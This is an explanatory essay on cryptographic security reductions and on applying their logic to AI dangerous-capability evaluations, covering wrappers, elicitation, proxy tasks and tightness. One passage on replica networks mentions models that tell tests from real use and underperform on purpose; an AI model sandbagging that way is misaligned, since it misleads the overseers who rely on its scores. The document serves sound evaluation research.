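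Full-domain hash blocks both tricks by hashing the message before signing it. A hash function turns a message of any length into a number that looks random, and here that number can fall anywhere in the range of the RSA shuffle (the "full domain"). The signer applies the reverse shuffle to the hash, and the recipient cubes the signature and compares the result with the hash. An attacker who starts from the signature 7 now has to find a message whose hash is 13. To use the multiplication trick, an attacker has to find three messages where two of the hashes multiply to give the third.

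That deals with two attacks, but a proof has to deal with every attack, so it needs a definition of forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues rank attacks by how much the attacker gets to see. In the mildest, the attacker has only the public key. In the most severe, an adaptive chosen-message attack, the attacker can have any messages signed, choosing each one after studying the earlier signatures. A notary public faces something close to this, because a notary has to sign more or less whatever people bring in. Goldwasser and colleagues also rank the outcomes, from a total break, in which the attacker works out the secret key, down to an existential forgery, which is a valid signature on at least one new message, even if that message is gibberish.

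The usual definition of security for a signature scheme allows the forger the strongest kind of attack and counts even the least damaging forgery as a win. The forger receives the public key and may request signatures on messages of its choice. It wins if it outputs a message with a valid signature and never requested a signature on that message. (Otherwise it could win by returning a signature it had been given.) The scheme is secure if no efficient forger wins with more than negligible probability. Koblitz and Menezes criticize this definition but confirm that it is still the standard one. Bellare and Rogaway replace "efficient" and "negligible" with numbers. They limit the forger's running time, the number of signatures it requests and the number of hashes it computes, and then bound its probability of winning.

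The security of a scheme depends heavily on the kind of attack. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed a signature scheme in which signing means taking a square root modulo n, a product of two secret primes. If the attacker sees only signatures on messages that somebody else chose, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring n. But an attacker who can choose the messages can use the signatures to factor n. If n is 77, for example, the attacker can square 2 and ask for a signature on 4. The signer may return 9, which is also a square root of 4 modulo 77, since 81 is 77 + 4. Adding 9 and 2 gives 11, one of the secret primes. This works about half the time, and the attacker can repeat it.

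### The reduction

Suppose a program can forge full-domain-hash signatures. The reduction has to use it to solve the reference problem: given N, the exponent e and a random number y, find the x for which xᵉ leaves remainder y when divided by N.

The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, a black box that returns a fresh random number for each new message and the same number if that message is requested again. (Whether it's reasonable to treat a real hash function this way is a separate dispute.) The forger can't compute hashes on its own, so it has to request them, and in the proof the reduction supplies the answers. Garg (2026), in *Random Oracles, FDH, Schnorr, BLS*, distinguishes two advantages this gives the reduction. The reduction sees every message whose hash the forger requests, and it can choose the answers as long as they look random.

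Assume that the forger requests a message's hash before it requests a signature on that message or outputs a forgery of it. If it doesn't, the reduction can make the missing request itself. Let q be the maximum number of different messages hashed in this way. The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Start the forger with N and e as the public key.
2. Pick a random whole number j between 1 and q, and keep it hidden from the forger.
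3. When the forger requests the hash of a new message, pick a random number r, return the remainder of rᵉ as the hash, and write down r beside the message.
4. For the jth new message, return y instead.
5. When the forger requests a signature, return the r written beside that message. If it's the jth message, give up.
6. When the forger outputs a forgery, check which message it is for. If it's the jth, the signature is the answer x. If not, give up.

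In this example run, N = 55, e = 3 and y = 14. The forger requests four hashes, and the reduction has picked j = 3.

| Message | r | Hash that the forger receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Ann 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Pay Bob 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Pay Eve 900 | none | 14 |
| Pay Dan 5 | 12 | 23 |

If the forger requests a signature on "Pay Ann 10", the reduction returns 2. The forger can check that 2 cubed is 8, as required. Suppose the forger then outputs "Pay Eve 900" with the signature 9. This signature is valid because 9 cubed leaves the required remainder, 14. So 9 is the cube root of 14 that the reduction needed to find.

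The reduction can sign without the secret key because it picks the signature first and computes the hash from it, which takes only the public key. A real signer starts from the hash and needs the secret key to find the signature. The reduction's method works for every message except the one with y planted in it. If the forger had forged "Pay Dan 5" instead, the reduction would have gained only the cube root of 23, which is the 12 it had already picked as the signature.

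The forger cannot tell where y is, so whichever message it forges, the guess is right with probability at least 1/q. When the guess is right, the reduction never gives up at step 5, because a forgery counts only if the forger never requested a signature on that message. If the forger succeeds with probability ε, the reduction finds x with probability at least ε/q, and apart from running the forger it does little more than one RSA operation per hash.

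### Why the forger has to be fooled

The proof assumes only that the forger succeeds against a real signer with a real key. If the forger could distinguish the reduction from that signer, it might behave in any way at all, and the proof would fail. So every proof of this kind includes a simulation, which gives the adversary an environment it cannot distinguish from a real attack.

In this case, what the forger sees matches a real execution perfectly unless the reduction gives up. Cubing modulo 55 is a permutation, so if r is equally likely to be any number in the range, its cube is too. The planted y is also random, and the signatures are the only valid ones for those hashes. Reyzin writes in *More on Signatures and the Public-Key Infrastructure* that the forger's view is "exactly the same as in the real execution". A forger programmed to shut down if it detected a fake signer would therefore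 carry on.

Building a simulation is often much harder. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* describes an adversary who records encrypted traffic on a network all day and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each one based on what the previous ones revealed. It seems obvious that this adversary learns only the messages sent to those computers. To prove it, one would build a simulator that generates fake traffic and receives a computer's true messages only when the adversary breaks into it. But by then the fake traffic has already been sent and can't be changed, so when the adversary decrypts it with the computer's key, the messages are wrong.

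Cryptographers have designed encryption that lets the simulator explain its fake traffic afterwards, but the known versions need fresh keys and interaction between sender and receiver for every message. Most practitioners use ordinary encryption and trust their intuition. Damgård sees nothing wrong with that if they understand the risk. A failed simulation means that this method can't rule out an attack, but it doesn't show that one exists.

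In a successful simulation, the reduction can produce valid signatures without the secret key because it chooses the hash values. An attacker can't choose them and has to use the same hash function as everyone else. Without some such privilege, the reduction would itself be a method for forging signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle, which had persuaded some cryptographers that no signature scheme could be both provably as hard to forge as factoring and safe against chosen-message attacks. Such a proof contains a method for factoring with the help of a forger. An attacker could apparently use the same method with the real signer in place of the forger, since the signer also produces valid signatures on request. This attack works on Rabin's scheme. Rabin suggested adding random padding to each message before signing, which stops the attack but also breaks the proof.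 Goldwasser and colleagues designed a scheme in which the method works only for someone who can choose part of the public key. The reduction chooses that part when it sets up the forger, but an attacker can't, because the real signer has already fixed it. In full-domain hash, the reduction's control over the hash values has the same effect. An attacker without that control who wants the cube root of 14 would have to find a message that hashes to 14 before asking the signer for help.

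### Why the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of

This reduction treats the forger as a black box, like the reductions in complexity theory that use only a solver's answers. Bellare describes it as a simple "wrapper" that turns a program for breaking the scheme into one for breaking RSA. The forger might factor N, or exploit some relation between signatures that no mathematician has noticed. The six steps are the same in either case, so the proof covers every efficient forger the definition allows, including those that use attacks nobody has thought of.

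Damgård illustrates the value of a security proof with an older version of PKCS #1, a widely used standard for RSA encryption. That version had no such proof, and in the late 1990s Daniel Bleichenbacher found that an attacker could decrypt a message by sending altered versions of it to the receiver and watching which ones produced errors. The attack relied on these errors rather than on a mathematical method for undoing the RSA operation. If there had been a reduction from the RSA problem to breaking the standard under chosen-ciphertext attack, every efficient attack of this sort would also have been an efficient way to solve the RSA problem. Bleichenbacher's attack would then have been either impossible or a major discovery about RSA.

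RSA's owners then adopted OAEP, a scheme by Bellare and Rogaway that came with a proof. According to Bellare, OAEP resisted Bleichenbacher's attack even though its designers had not anticipated it. This is good evidence for the approach, though slightly awkward because another cryptographer later found a gap in the OAEP proof.

The reduction is also a procedure that somebody could run. Anyone with a working forger could use the reduction to compute RSA roots. One can already try this with small numbers. For N = 55, the forger can produce signatures by factoring 55, and the reduction, which isn't given the factors, will find the cube root of y in about one run out of q. Some published proofs have reductions that nobody can run, because they rely on algorithms that exist mathematically but that nobody knows how to construct. Koblitz and Menezes consider the practical meaning of those proofs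 highly doubtful.

### What the theorem says

For full-domain hash, the proof shows that if no algorithm of a certain speed can undo RSA on random numbers with more than a certain small probability, and the hash function behaves like a random one, then no forger of roughly the same speed can succeed with more than a somewhat larger probability.

The theorem doesn't prove that the RSA problem is hard, and Damgård points out that nobody can prove this of any concrete problem in the sense that cryptography needs. The evidence for RSA is a record of failed attacks, the same kind of evidence that Athena had for Kerberos. But there is much more of it, because thousands of researchers have worked on RSA and few would bother to attack one company's signature product. With a reduction, that record also counts as evidence for the product's security. The reduction also shows researchers where to focus,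 since a flaw in the product (within the definition) would have to come from RSA or the hash function.

If someone found a forger, we couldn't tell from the theorem alone whether the RSA problem was easier than assumed or the hash function didn't behave like a random one. A forger that exploited a quirk of a particular hash function might fail completely against a random one, and then the reduction could not use it to solve the RSA problem.

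Breaking RSA might be easier than factoring, so a guarantee based on the hardness of factoring requires a different scheme. Bellare and Rogaway give one in the same paper. It replaces RSA with Rabin's square roots and randomises the hash, and an algorithm that forges its signatures could be used to factor n.

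## Carrying the form over to AI: from a threat-solver to a test-passer

The proof for full-domain hash starts with an arbitrary forger and builds a program around it that solves the RSA problem. An inability argument can similarly start with any system that could carry out the threat and describe a wrapper, meaning the instructions, tools and input conversion that would let the system do the proxy task. If the wrapper works for every such system, the implication claim is true, and a model that fails the proxy task inside the wrapper can't carry out the threat.

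In complexity theory terms, the proxy reduces to the threat, so the threat is at least as hard as the proxy. The proxy corresponds to the RSA problem in the signature proof, and carrying out the threat corresponds to forging a signature.

As a harmless example, suppose the "threat" is beating a chess grandmaster, and the proxy is a set of puzzles that ask for checkmate in two moves. One program that beats grandmasters accepts only the moves of a game played from the start. The wrapper therefore has to find a legal series of moves that leads to the puzzle's position, enter them and read the program's reply. Even then the program might fail, because it may play a move that wins more slowly. If the evaluators accept any winning move, a program that beats grandmasters should nearly always pass.

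### The wrapper is part of the test

Typing a puzzle position directly into that chess program would produce an error message, which isn't evidence of how well the program plays. The implication claim is about a system inside a wrapper, so the model has to be tested inside the same wrapper. If a developer argues that any capable attacker could solve a hacking puzzle with certain tools, but tests the model without them, the model's failure doesn't show that it isn't a capable attacker.

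Elicitation can also change a score a great deal. CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training on CAPTCHAs raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on a set of them from 39.3% to 84.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 56.8% without that training. The training may have taught Qwen something new instead of revealing what it could already do, but this matters little to an inability argument, which has to hold even if other people obtain the model and train it further.

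When the threat involves a person, the wrapper must include one too. In the cyberattack template, a non-expert carries out the attack with a model's help, so the argument implies that the person and model together would pass the proxy. A model that fails the proxy alone might pass with someone to correct its mistakes. Testing the two together isn't enough either. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker with technical skills could build the model into an automated agent, which might achieve more than the same attacker would by chatting with it.

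A model might also fail the test because its safety training makes it refuse. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may need versions without safety training, even where the public gets only monitored access.

When in doubt, evaluators should let the wrapper give more help. A helpful hint won't normally make a capable model fail, so failure despite the hint is still evidence that the model can't do the dangerous task. But more help also lets weaker models pass. If the wrapper does nearly all of the test task itself, every model passes, and the test can't rule out the dangerous capability in any of them.

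### What a pass and a failure can show

The direction of the reduction determines which results are informative:

| | The model fails the proxy | The model passes the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy no harder than the threat | It cannot carry out the threat | It may or may not be able to |
| Proxy at least as hard as the threat | It may or may not be able to | It can carry out the threat |

An inability argument needs a proxy that is no harder than the threat. The developer wants to draw a conclusion from failure, so if the proxy is finding software flaws and the threat is an attack on a power company, the developer has to show that someone who is bad at finding flaws couldn't carry out the attack. It is a mistake to justify the proxy by explaining how skill at finding flaws would help an attacker, because that concerns what a model could do if it passed. A helicopter would help anyone reach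 the top of a mountain, but people also get there without one. The wedding planner made the same mistake by reducing seating to satisfiability.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gets the direction right by advising evaluators to work out from a threat model which capabilities the attack requires. Barnett and Thiergart give the exact condition, that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Even a plainly relevant proxy can easily fail this condition. For example, one sample proxy from Clymer and colleagues is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. A system that knew one method thoroughly and nothing about the others could score less than that.

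A very easy proxy, such as sorting a list, meets the condition but is useless once models pass it. Evaluators therefore want the hardest proxy that every capable attacker would still pass. If a model passes that proxy, the developer can no longer use it to argue that the model is incapable of the threat, but the pass doesn't show that the threat is feasible. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a pass establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. If the proxy is strictly easier than the threat, that bound lies below the threat. To show that the threat is feasible, a model has to pass a task at least as hard as the threat, or very close to it, such as the attack that OpenAI's Astra built against a hardened browser.

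There are at least three ways to build the implication claim. The example for each is a non-expert who uses an AI model to break into a power company's network.

### The proxy as a step in every route

Suppose every way of carrying out the threat includes a certain step, and the proxy tests that step. Then any system that can carry out the threat can do the step, and the wrapper only has to present that step on its own. The developer has to show that the threat can't be carried out without the step, that attackers can't have someone else do it, and that the proxy is no harder than the step would be in a real attack.

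Finding a new software flaw fails on the first two counts. An attacker can use a published flaw that the company hasn't fixed, buy an unpublished one, or trick an employee into handing over a password. Evaluators can try to repair the argument by listing the routes and testing a necessary step in each:

- To use a new flaw, the attacker has to find it and then exploit it.
- To use a published or purchased flaw, the attacker only has to exploit it.
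- To trick an employee, the attacker has to write a convincing message.

A model that can't exploit flaws can't take the first two routes, even if it can find the flaws. But the developer also has to show that the model can't write a convincing message, and most chatbots probably can. The argument fails if even one route is open, so the developer would have to look for a later step that an attacker who gets in by trickery also needs, such as finding the control systems once inside the network.

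The proxy may also be harder than the step. People who write hacking puzzles for competitions want them to be tricky, while a power company may run neglected software with an obvious flaw. A model could fail the puzzles and still break into the power company's systems.

This construction lacks the main advantage of a cryptographic reduction, which is that nobody has to list the methods of attack. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators might be able to justify such a list for human attackers, if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify one for an AI system acting on its own, which might use "inhuman" methods that don't require the proxy skill.

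### The proxy as the threat with obstacles removed

Evaluators can instead copy the whole task and make it easier. They might build a replica of the company's network and switch off the monitoring. If the model can't break into the unmonitored replica, it presumably can't break into the monitored original. Evaluators don't have to list the possible routes of attack, because a capable attacker can use any of them in the replica.

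The developer has to show that everything the evaluators removed would only have hindered the attacker. This can be false. An attacker might get in through a flaw in monitoring software, for example, and a replica usually has no employees to trick. Cutting the model off from the internet makes a test safer but may also remove something the model needs, as Irregular's sandboxes perhaps did in its tests of Astra.

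Cryptographers also test weakened versions of ciphers, and their experience shows what it takes to prove that a weakened version is easier to break. AES is the standard cipher for most encrypted data. Its 128-bit version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, mixing in a different round key each time. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds, as an AI model did in 2026 with seven-round AES. Intuitively, seven rounds should be no harder to break than ten.

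If all the round keys were independent random numbers, this would be easy to prove. Suppose someone has a method for breaking ten rounds, which may request encryptions of any messages it likes and then decrypts a new ciphertext. Here is how to use it to break seven rounds:

1. Pick three random round keys.
2. When the method requests the encryption of a message, get the seven-round encryption and apply three more rounds with the chosen keys.
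3. Take the seven-round ciphertext to be broken, apply the same three rounds, and give the result to the method.
4. The method returns the original message.

A toy cipher shows this with small numbers. Each round adds a key, multiplies by 7 and keeps the last two digits. With secret keys 12 and 45, two rounds turn the message 30 into 94 and then 73. Someone who sees only 73 can pick a third key, say 8, and apply another round to get 67. A method for breaking three rounds will then turn 67 back into 30.

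What the ten-round method sees is exactly what a real ten-round cipher with independent keys would produce, so the simulation is perfect. (AES leaves out one mixing operation in its last round, but this operation uses no key, so the reduction can put it back.)

*Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) proves more generally that when several ciphers with independent keys run one after another, the chain is at least as hard to break as the first cipher. It may be easier to break than a later one, because some attacks rely on knowing what sort of message to expect, such as English text. A reduction can add ciphers to the end without changing the message. If it adds one at the start instead, the message corresponding to a given ciphertext becomes gibberish, and an attack that relies on English text may fail.

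Shortened tasks for AI models have a similar asymmetry. A system that can carry out a whole attack can carry out its opening stages, so a model that fails a test of those stages can't carry out the whole attack. A test that starts halfway is less reliable because the model has to continue from someone else's work, using their notes and tools, and a system that does well with its own notes might fail with theirs.

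The proof for seven rounds doesn't work for AES itself, because AES computes all of its round keys from a single secret key. In the 128-bit version, anyone who knows one round key can work out all the others. To add rounds eight to ten properly, the reduction would need the round keys that belong with the unknown first seven, and having those would already break the cipher. If it picks random keys instead, the ten-round method will almost certainly get ciphertexts that no AES key could produce, which it isn't guaranteed to work on.

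Linked keys can even make a longer cipher weaker. Kelsey (1998), in a message to a mailing list, gives an example based on DES, then the American encryption standard. The first stage encrypts with one key and then another, and the later stages decrypt with the same two keys in reverse order, which undoes the first stage and reveals the message. Nobody expects the last three rounds of AES to weaken it this way, but the claim that seven rounds are easier to break than the full cipher rests on that judgement, not on a proof. Claims that a simplified hacking exercise is easier than a real attack also rest on judgement, usually with much less study behind it.

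### The proxy disguised as the threat

The signature proof embeds the RSA problem in what looks like an ordinary forging session, without removing anything from the forger's task. Evaluators could similarly install a harmless program with a known flaw in the replica network as if it were the company's remote-login software. Any system able to break into the company would attack the replica and, with luck, find and exploit the flaw, which solves the puzzle.

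Relying on luck is harder here than in the signature proof, where the forger can't tell which message contains the planted number. A hacker can see all the entrances and will choose the easiest. If that isn't the planted flaw, the hacker breaks in without solving the puzzle. The evaluators could close every other entrance, but then the replica might be harder to enter than a real company.

Real attackers also choose their targets. To conclude that a model can't break into any power company, the developer needs a replica no harder to break into than the easiest company, which the evaluators have probably never examined.

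The disguise also has to work. The simulation in the signature proof is perfect, but nobody has a comparable proof for a replica network, where a model may notice that there is no traffic or that the files are suspiciously tidy. Suspicion alone doesn't weaken the argument, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would perform equally badly in tests and real attacks. It has a problem if the model can tell the two apart and does worse in the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that if a model may have underperformed on purpose, its scores are only lower bounds on its ability.

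### CAPTCHAs and hard AI problems

Cryptographers have already written reductions in which the solver is an AI program. The best-known are in *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), who wanted a test that humans pass and computers fail. They recognised that nobody could prove that no program passes such a test, since in their view the human brain is a program that does. So they followed the cryptographers' approach and reduced an unsolved problem to passing the test.

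Their definition requires that most people can pass the test. It also requires a hard AI problem and a program A that can solve that problem by calling any program B that passes the test more often than a stated rate. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it often enough within a time limit, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. The test's code must be public, so its difficulty can't depend on keeping the code secret.

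One of their tests, MATCHA, shows an original picture beside a distorted one, and the solver has to decide whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. The underlying AI problem is to find a distorted picture's original in a known collection. To solve it, A pairs the distorted picture with each original, keeps the originals for which B answers yes, and picks one of those at random.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures and B passes the test 99% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues' bound guarantees that A is right at least 4.7% of the time. The figure is low because B may still answer yes to up to 2% of the wrong pictures, which leaves about 20 false matches alongside the true one. But 4.7% is far better than guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time if all the pictures were equally likely.

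This is the direction an inability argument needs. The harmful activity is passing the test and then, for example, opening thousands of email accounts. Anyone whose program could do that would also have made progress on an unsolved AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win, because either the test keeps the programs out or AI research advances. They acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

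Websites mostly used simpler tests. Yahoo's test showed a distorted word, and nobody had proved that a program able to read it could also read text distorted in other ways. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik soon wrote a program that passed it about 80% of the time. A neural network designed to read house numbers in street photographs later solved the hardest of Google's text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy, according to *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013).

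Websites moved on to grids of photographs in which the user has to click on every bus or staircase. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, solved all of Google's grids with a publicly available image-recognition model that they had trained a little further. They also found that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human, although the test was supposed to rely on a hard AI problem.

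Logic puzzles worked as CAPTCHAs for only a little longer. In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), and every AI model tested scored well below that. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best models were solving 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, which require swapping two cells to complete a row. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four of them read distorted text without error, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% across all ten kinds. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the model also had to produce a plausible trail of mouse movements and clicks.

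This happened because the AI problems stopped being hard, and it didn't require anyone to find a mistake in a reduction. An inability argument can fail the same way, because once models can do the proxy, even a valid wrapper can't show that they are unable to do the dangerous task.

Liu and colleagues responded by designing 27 new kinds of puzzle, on which people score close to 100% and leading models score below 10%. They looked for weaknesses in current models, tried out candidate puzzles, and kept the ones that people could solve and the models couldn't, rather than deriving puzzles from a hard AI problem. That is a sensible way to build a defence for the next year or so, but it shows only that the models fail these puzzles, with no claim about what that failure implies. Some of the failures also look shallow. In one jigsaw puzzle, the model looked at the right part of the screen, never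 dragged a piece, and clicked "Submit". It's hard to infer from this what else the model can't do.

### Detecting adversarial examples

A reduction can also expose results that are too good to be true. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly to make an AI classifier mislabel it. One defence is a classifier that still labels such inputs correctly. Another is a detector, which may refuse to label a suspicious input. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that building a detector isn't much easier if one ignores computing time, though most researchers had thought it was easier.

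Suppose a detector withstands every alteration up to a distance of 8, on some measure of how different two images are. This means that it labels the original correctly and, for anything within 8 of the original, either gives the right label or refuses. The following classifier then withstands alterations up to a distance of 4:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
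2. If it refuses, search every image within a distance of 4 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives to that one.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within 4 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right.

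The search would take impossibly long, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that it's still informative because a lack of training data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the reduction needs no extra data. This is the weakest part of the argument, because if someone found a way to get much more robustness out of unlimited computing time, an impressive detector would no longer imply a surprising classifier.

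Tramèr then examined the claims made for 14 published detectors and worked out what each implied. Twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Either the inventors had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or the claims were wrong. The reduction can't show which, but other researchers later broke a number of these detectors. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defence.

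Evaluators could use the same check when a model fails a proxy test. Suppose a model has already broken into a hardened browser, and a simple wrapper would let any system that can do this solve a beginner's hacking puzzle. If the model then fails the puzzle, the test is most likely faulty.

### Prediction by similarity

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want proxies that predict uplift, rather than an implication from one task to another. Uplift is how many times better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. In their illustrative scheme, experts rate each task on 18 scales, such as complexity, knowledge of chemistry and ease of detection, and a formula turns the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers first check that the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, then extend the prediction to less similar ones.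 The suggested standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in cases not used to fit the prediction.

This has some advantages over an implication claim. Nobody has to list every route to the threat, the tests include people, and the result comes with an error rate. To avoid missing dangers, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, for example a fivefold one, and they don't accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety.

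But an R² of 0.25 is a low standard for ruling out a catastrophe. At that level, using the proxy to predict the threat score makes the typical error only 13% smaller than always guessing the average. If the proxy and threat scores follow a joint bell curve, 28% of systems that score one standard deviation below average on the proxy would be above average on the threat. The threshold in the paper's appendix is even lower, a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06 and raises the 28% to 40%.

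The similarity score is also symmetric, like correlation, so it can't express that one task is no harder than the other. In the appendix's worked example, the formula gives a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of meeting the standard, but it would still give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance. Vaccaro and colleagues made up the numbers in the formula for illustration and say that real data should replace them.

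Those data will be hard to get. Validating a proxy requires measuring uplift on the target task too, but researchers need proxies because many target tasks are too dangerous to run. They can validate on milder tasks and extrapolate, but that assumes the relationship still holds for the dangerous task, which is what they need to show. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the link between test results and real-world harm as an unsolved problem, partly because real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

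A predictive study can tolerate some unforeseen routes, because a system that fails the proxy but manages the target counts as an error in its data. A single missed route makes an implication claim false. But the study's data cover only the routes that earlier systems used, and a new model may be dangerous because it finds another.

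## Tightness: how much difficulty survives the reduction

The reduction for full-domain hash works only if the forger chooses the one message with y planted in its hash, so it solves the RSA problem much less often than the forger succeeds. If the forger requests a thousand hashes and succeeds half the time, the reduction may succeed only once in 2,000 runs. The proof therefore shows that forging is at least a thousandth as hard as the RSA problem, and that factor of a thousand matters when choosing a key size.

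Cryptographers call this factor the tightness gap. Suppose an adversary runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a solver that runs for time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. The gap is then T′ε / (Tε′).

Repeating an algorithm until it works takes T/ε steps on average. The gap is the solver's average time per success divided by the adversary's. If the forger above takes an hour per run, a forgery takes two hours on average and an RSA solution takes 2,000 hours, so the gap is 1,000. A reduction is tight if the gap is close to 1, and loose if it's large.

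### Full-domain hash in numbers

In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway suggested planning for a forger that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and obtains 2³⁰ signatures. The gap in their proof is the sum of the two, which is almost exactly 2⁶⁰. Suppose that solving the RSA problem costs 2¹²⁸ steps, a common target today. The proof then guarantees only that a forgery costs at least 2¹²⁸ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸ steps. (This ignores the RSA operation that the reduction performs for every hash, which lowers the figure further.)

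Bernstein (2024), in *FO derandomization sometimes damages security*, estimates that an attacker who devotes 65 megawatts to hashing can compute 2⁸⁵ hashes a year. At that rate, 2⁶⁸ hashes take about four minutes. The proof doesn't rule out forging with that few hashes, though forging may be harder in practice.

A designer can restore the guarantee with a longer key. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that full-domain hash needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match what a tightly proved scheme guarantees with 1,024 bits. The time for an RSA operation grows roughly with the cube of the length of the modulus, so signing would take nearly 40 times as long.

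A better proof can tighten the reduction without changing the scheme. Coron did this in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* by planting y in many hashes instead of one. For most messages his reduction still returns rᵉ as the hash, but for some it returns y times rᵉ, which looks just as random. Take N = 55, exponent 3, y = 14 and r = 2. The hash containing y is 14 × 8 = 112, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55. A forger that signs this message returns 18, because 18 cubed also leaves remainder 2. Dividing 18 by r gives 9, the cube root of 14 that the reduction has to find.

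But the reduction can't sign a message with y in its hash, so it fails if the forger requests that signature. Planting y in more hashes makes the forgery more likely to be useful, but it also makes such a request more likely. If the forger obtains s signatures, the best compromise is to plant y in the hash of one message out of s + 1. The reduction then answers all the requests about 37% of the time, and the gap is about 2.7 times s. With 1,000 hashes and 9 signatures, for example, the reduction can use one successful forgery in 26, compared with one in 1,000 before.

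The bound no longer depends on the number of hashes. This matters because a forger can compute hashes privately, limited only by its computing power. It has to get signatures from the signer, though, and as Coron points out, the signer can refuse to sign more than 2³⁰ messages.

Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang later removed nearly all of the remaining gap with a small change to the scheme. Their signer adds one bit to each message before hashing it, and always uses the same bit for the same message. The reduction can sign each message with one value of the bit and has planted y under the other. The forger can't tell which value is which, so half of its forgeries are useful.

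| Scheme and proof | Tightness gap | Guaranteed cost of a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Full-domain hash, first proof | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁶⁸ |
| Full-domain hash, Coron's proof | about 2³⁰ | about 2⁹⁸ (nearer 2⁹⁷ with the factor of 2.7) |
| Katz and Wang's variant | about 2 | about 2¹²⁷ |

The first two rows describe the same scheme, so half of the original gap, measured in powers of two, came from the proof rather than from any weakness in the signatures. It's also hard to believe that one extra bit makes forging hundreds of millions of times harder in practice. Coron later argued that no reduction for the unmodified scheme could have a loss factor smaller than the number of signatures, but Kakvi and Kiltz, in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, found a flaw in that argument.

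### Guarantees that looseness emptied

The Blum–Blum–Shub generator stretches a short random number into a long string of bits that should look random. It repeatedly squares the number modulo N, a product of two secret primes, and outputs the last few bits of each result. According to a theorem, telling the output from random bits is as hard as factoring N, provided that the number of bits output per squaring grows no faster than log log N. Some people took this to mean that a 768-bit N allows nine bits per squaring, since the base-2 logarithm of 768 is about 9.6.

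But the theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular size. Two versions of the proof do give numbers, and Koblitz and Menezes applied them to 768 bits and nine digits. One version guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time was below a huge negative number, and the other only against those whose running time was below 2 to a large negative power. Every real program takes at least one step, so neither version ruled out any real adversary.

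One of those proofs, in Sidorenko and Schoenmakers's *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator* (2005), shows where the difficulty is lost. The reduction starts with a program that can tell the generator's output from random bits slightly better than chance. Turning this into a program that predicts single bits divides its advantage by the length of the output. A further step divides it by 511 if the generator outputs nine bits per squaring. Together, these steps shrink a 10% advantage on a million bits of output to about two in ten billion. To detect so small an advantage by majority vote, the reduction would have to run the program more than 10¹⁹ times for each bit it recovers. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers sensibly fix the security level first, then use their formula to work out which N and how many bits per squaring achieve it with the least computation. In one of their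 examples, the best choice is five bits.

QUAD, a stream cipher from 2006, came with a loose security proof based on the difficulty of solving quadratic equations in many unknowns, which is NP-hard. Its designers reported speeds for three versions. *Analysis of QUAD* (Chen, 2007) lists these as having 160, 40 and 20 unknowns, with more possible values for each unknown in the versions with fewer unknowns. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2007) attacked all three. They broke one version of the cipher outright, broke the underlying equations of another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third. Only the third result is purely about tightness. In the second case, the equations were too small to be hard to solve, which NP-hardness doesn't rule out.

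In both cases the designers could have found the problem with simple arithmetic. A loss that comes from the number of users is easier to overlook. Most security definitions give the adversary one user to attack, but a real attacker may be satisfied with breaking into any user's account. The natural reduction turns an attack on any of n users into an attack on one particular user by guessing which user the adversary will break, and the guess is right with probability 1/n.

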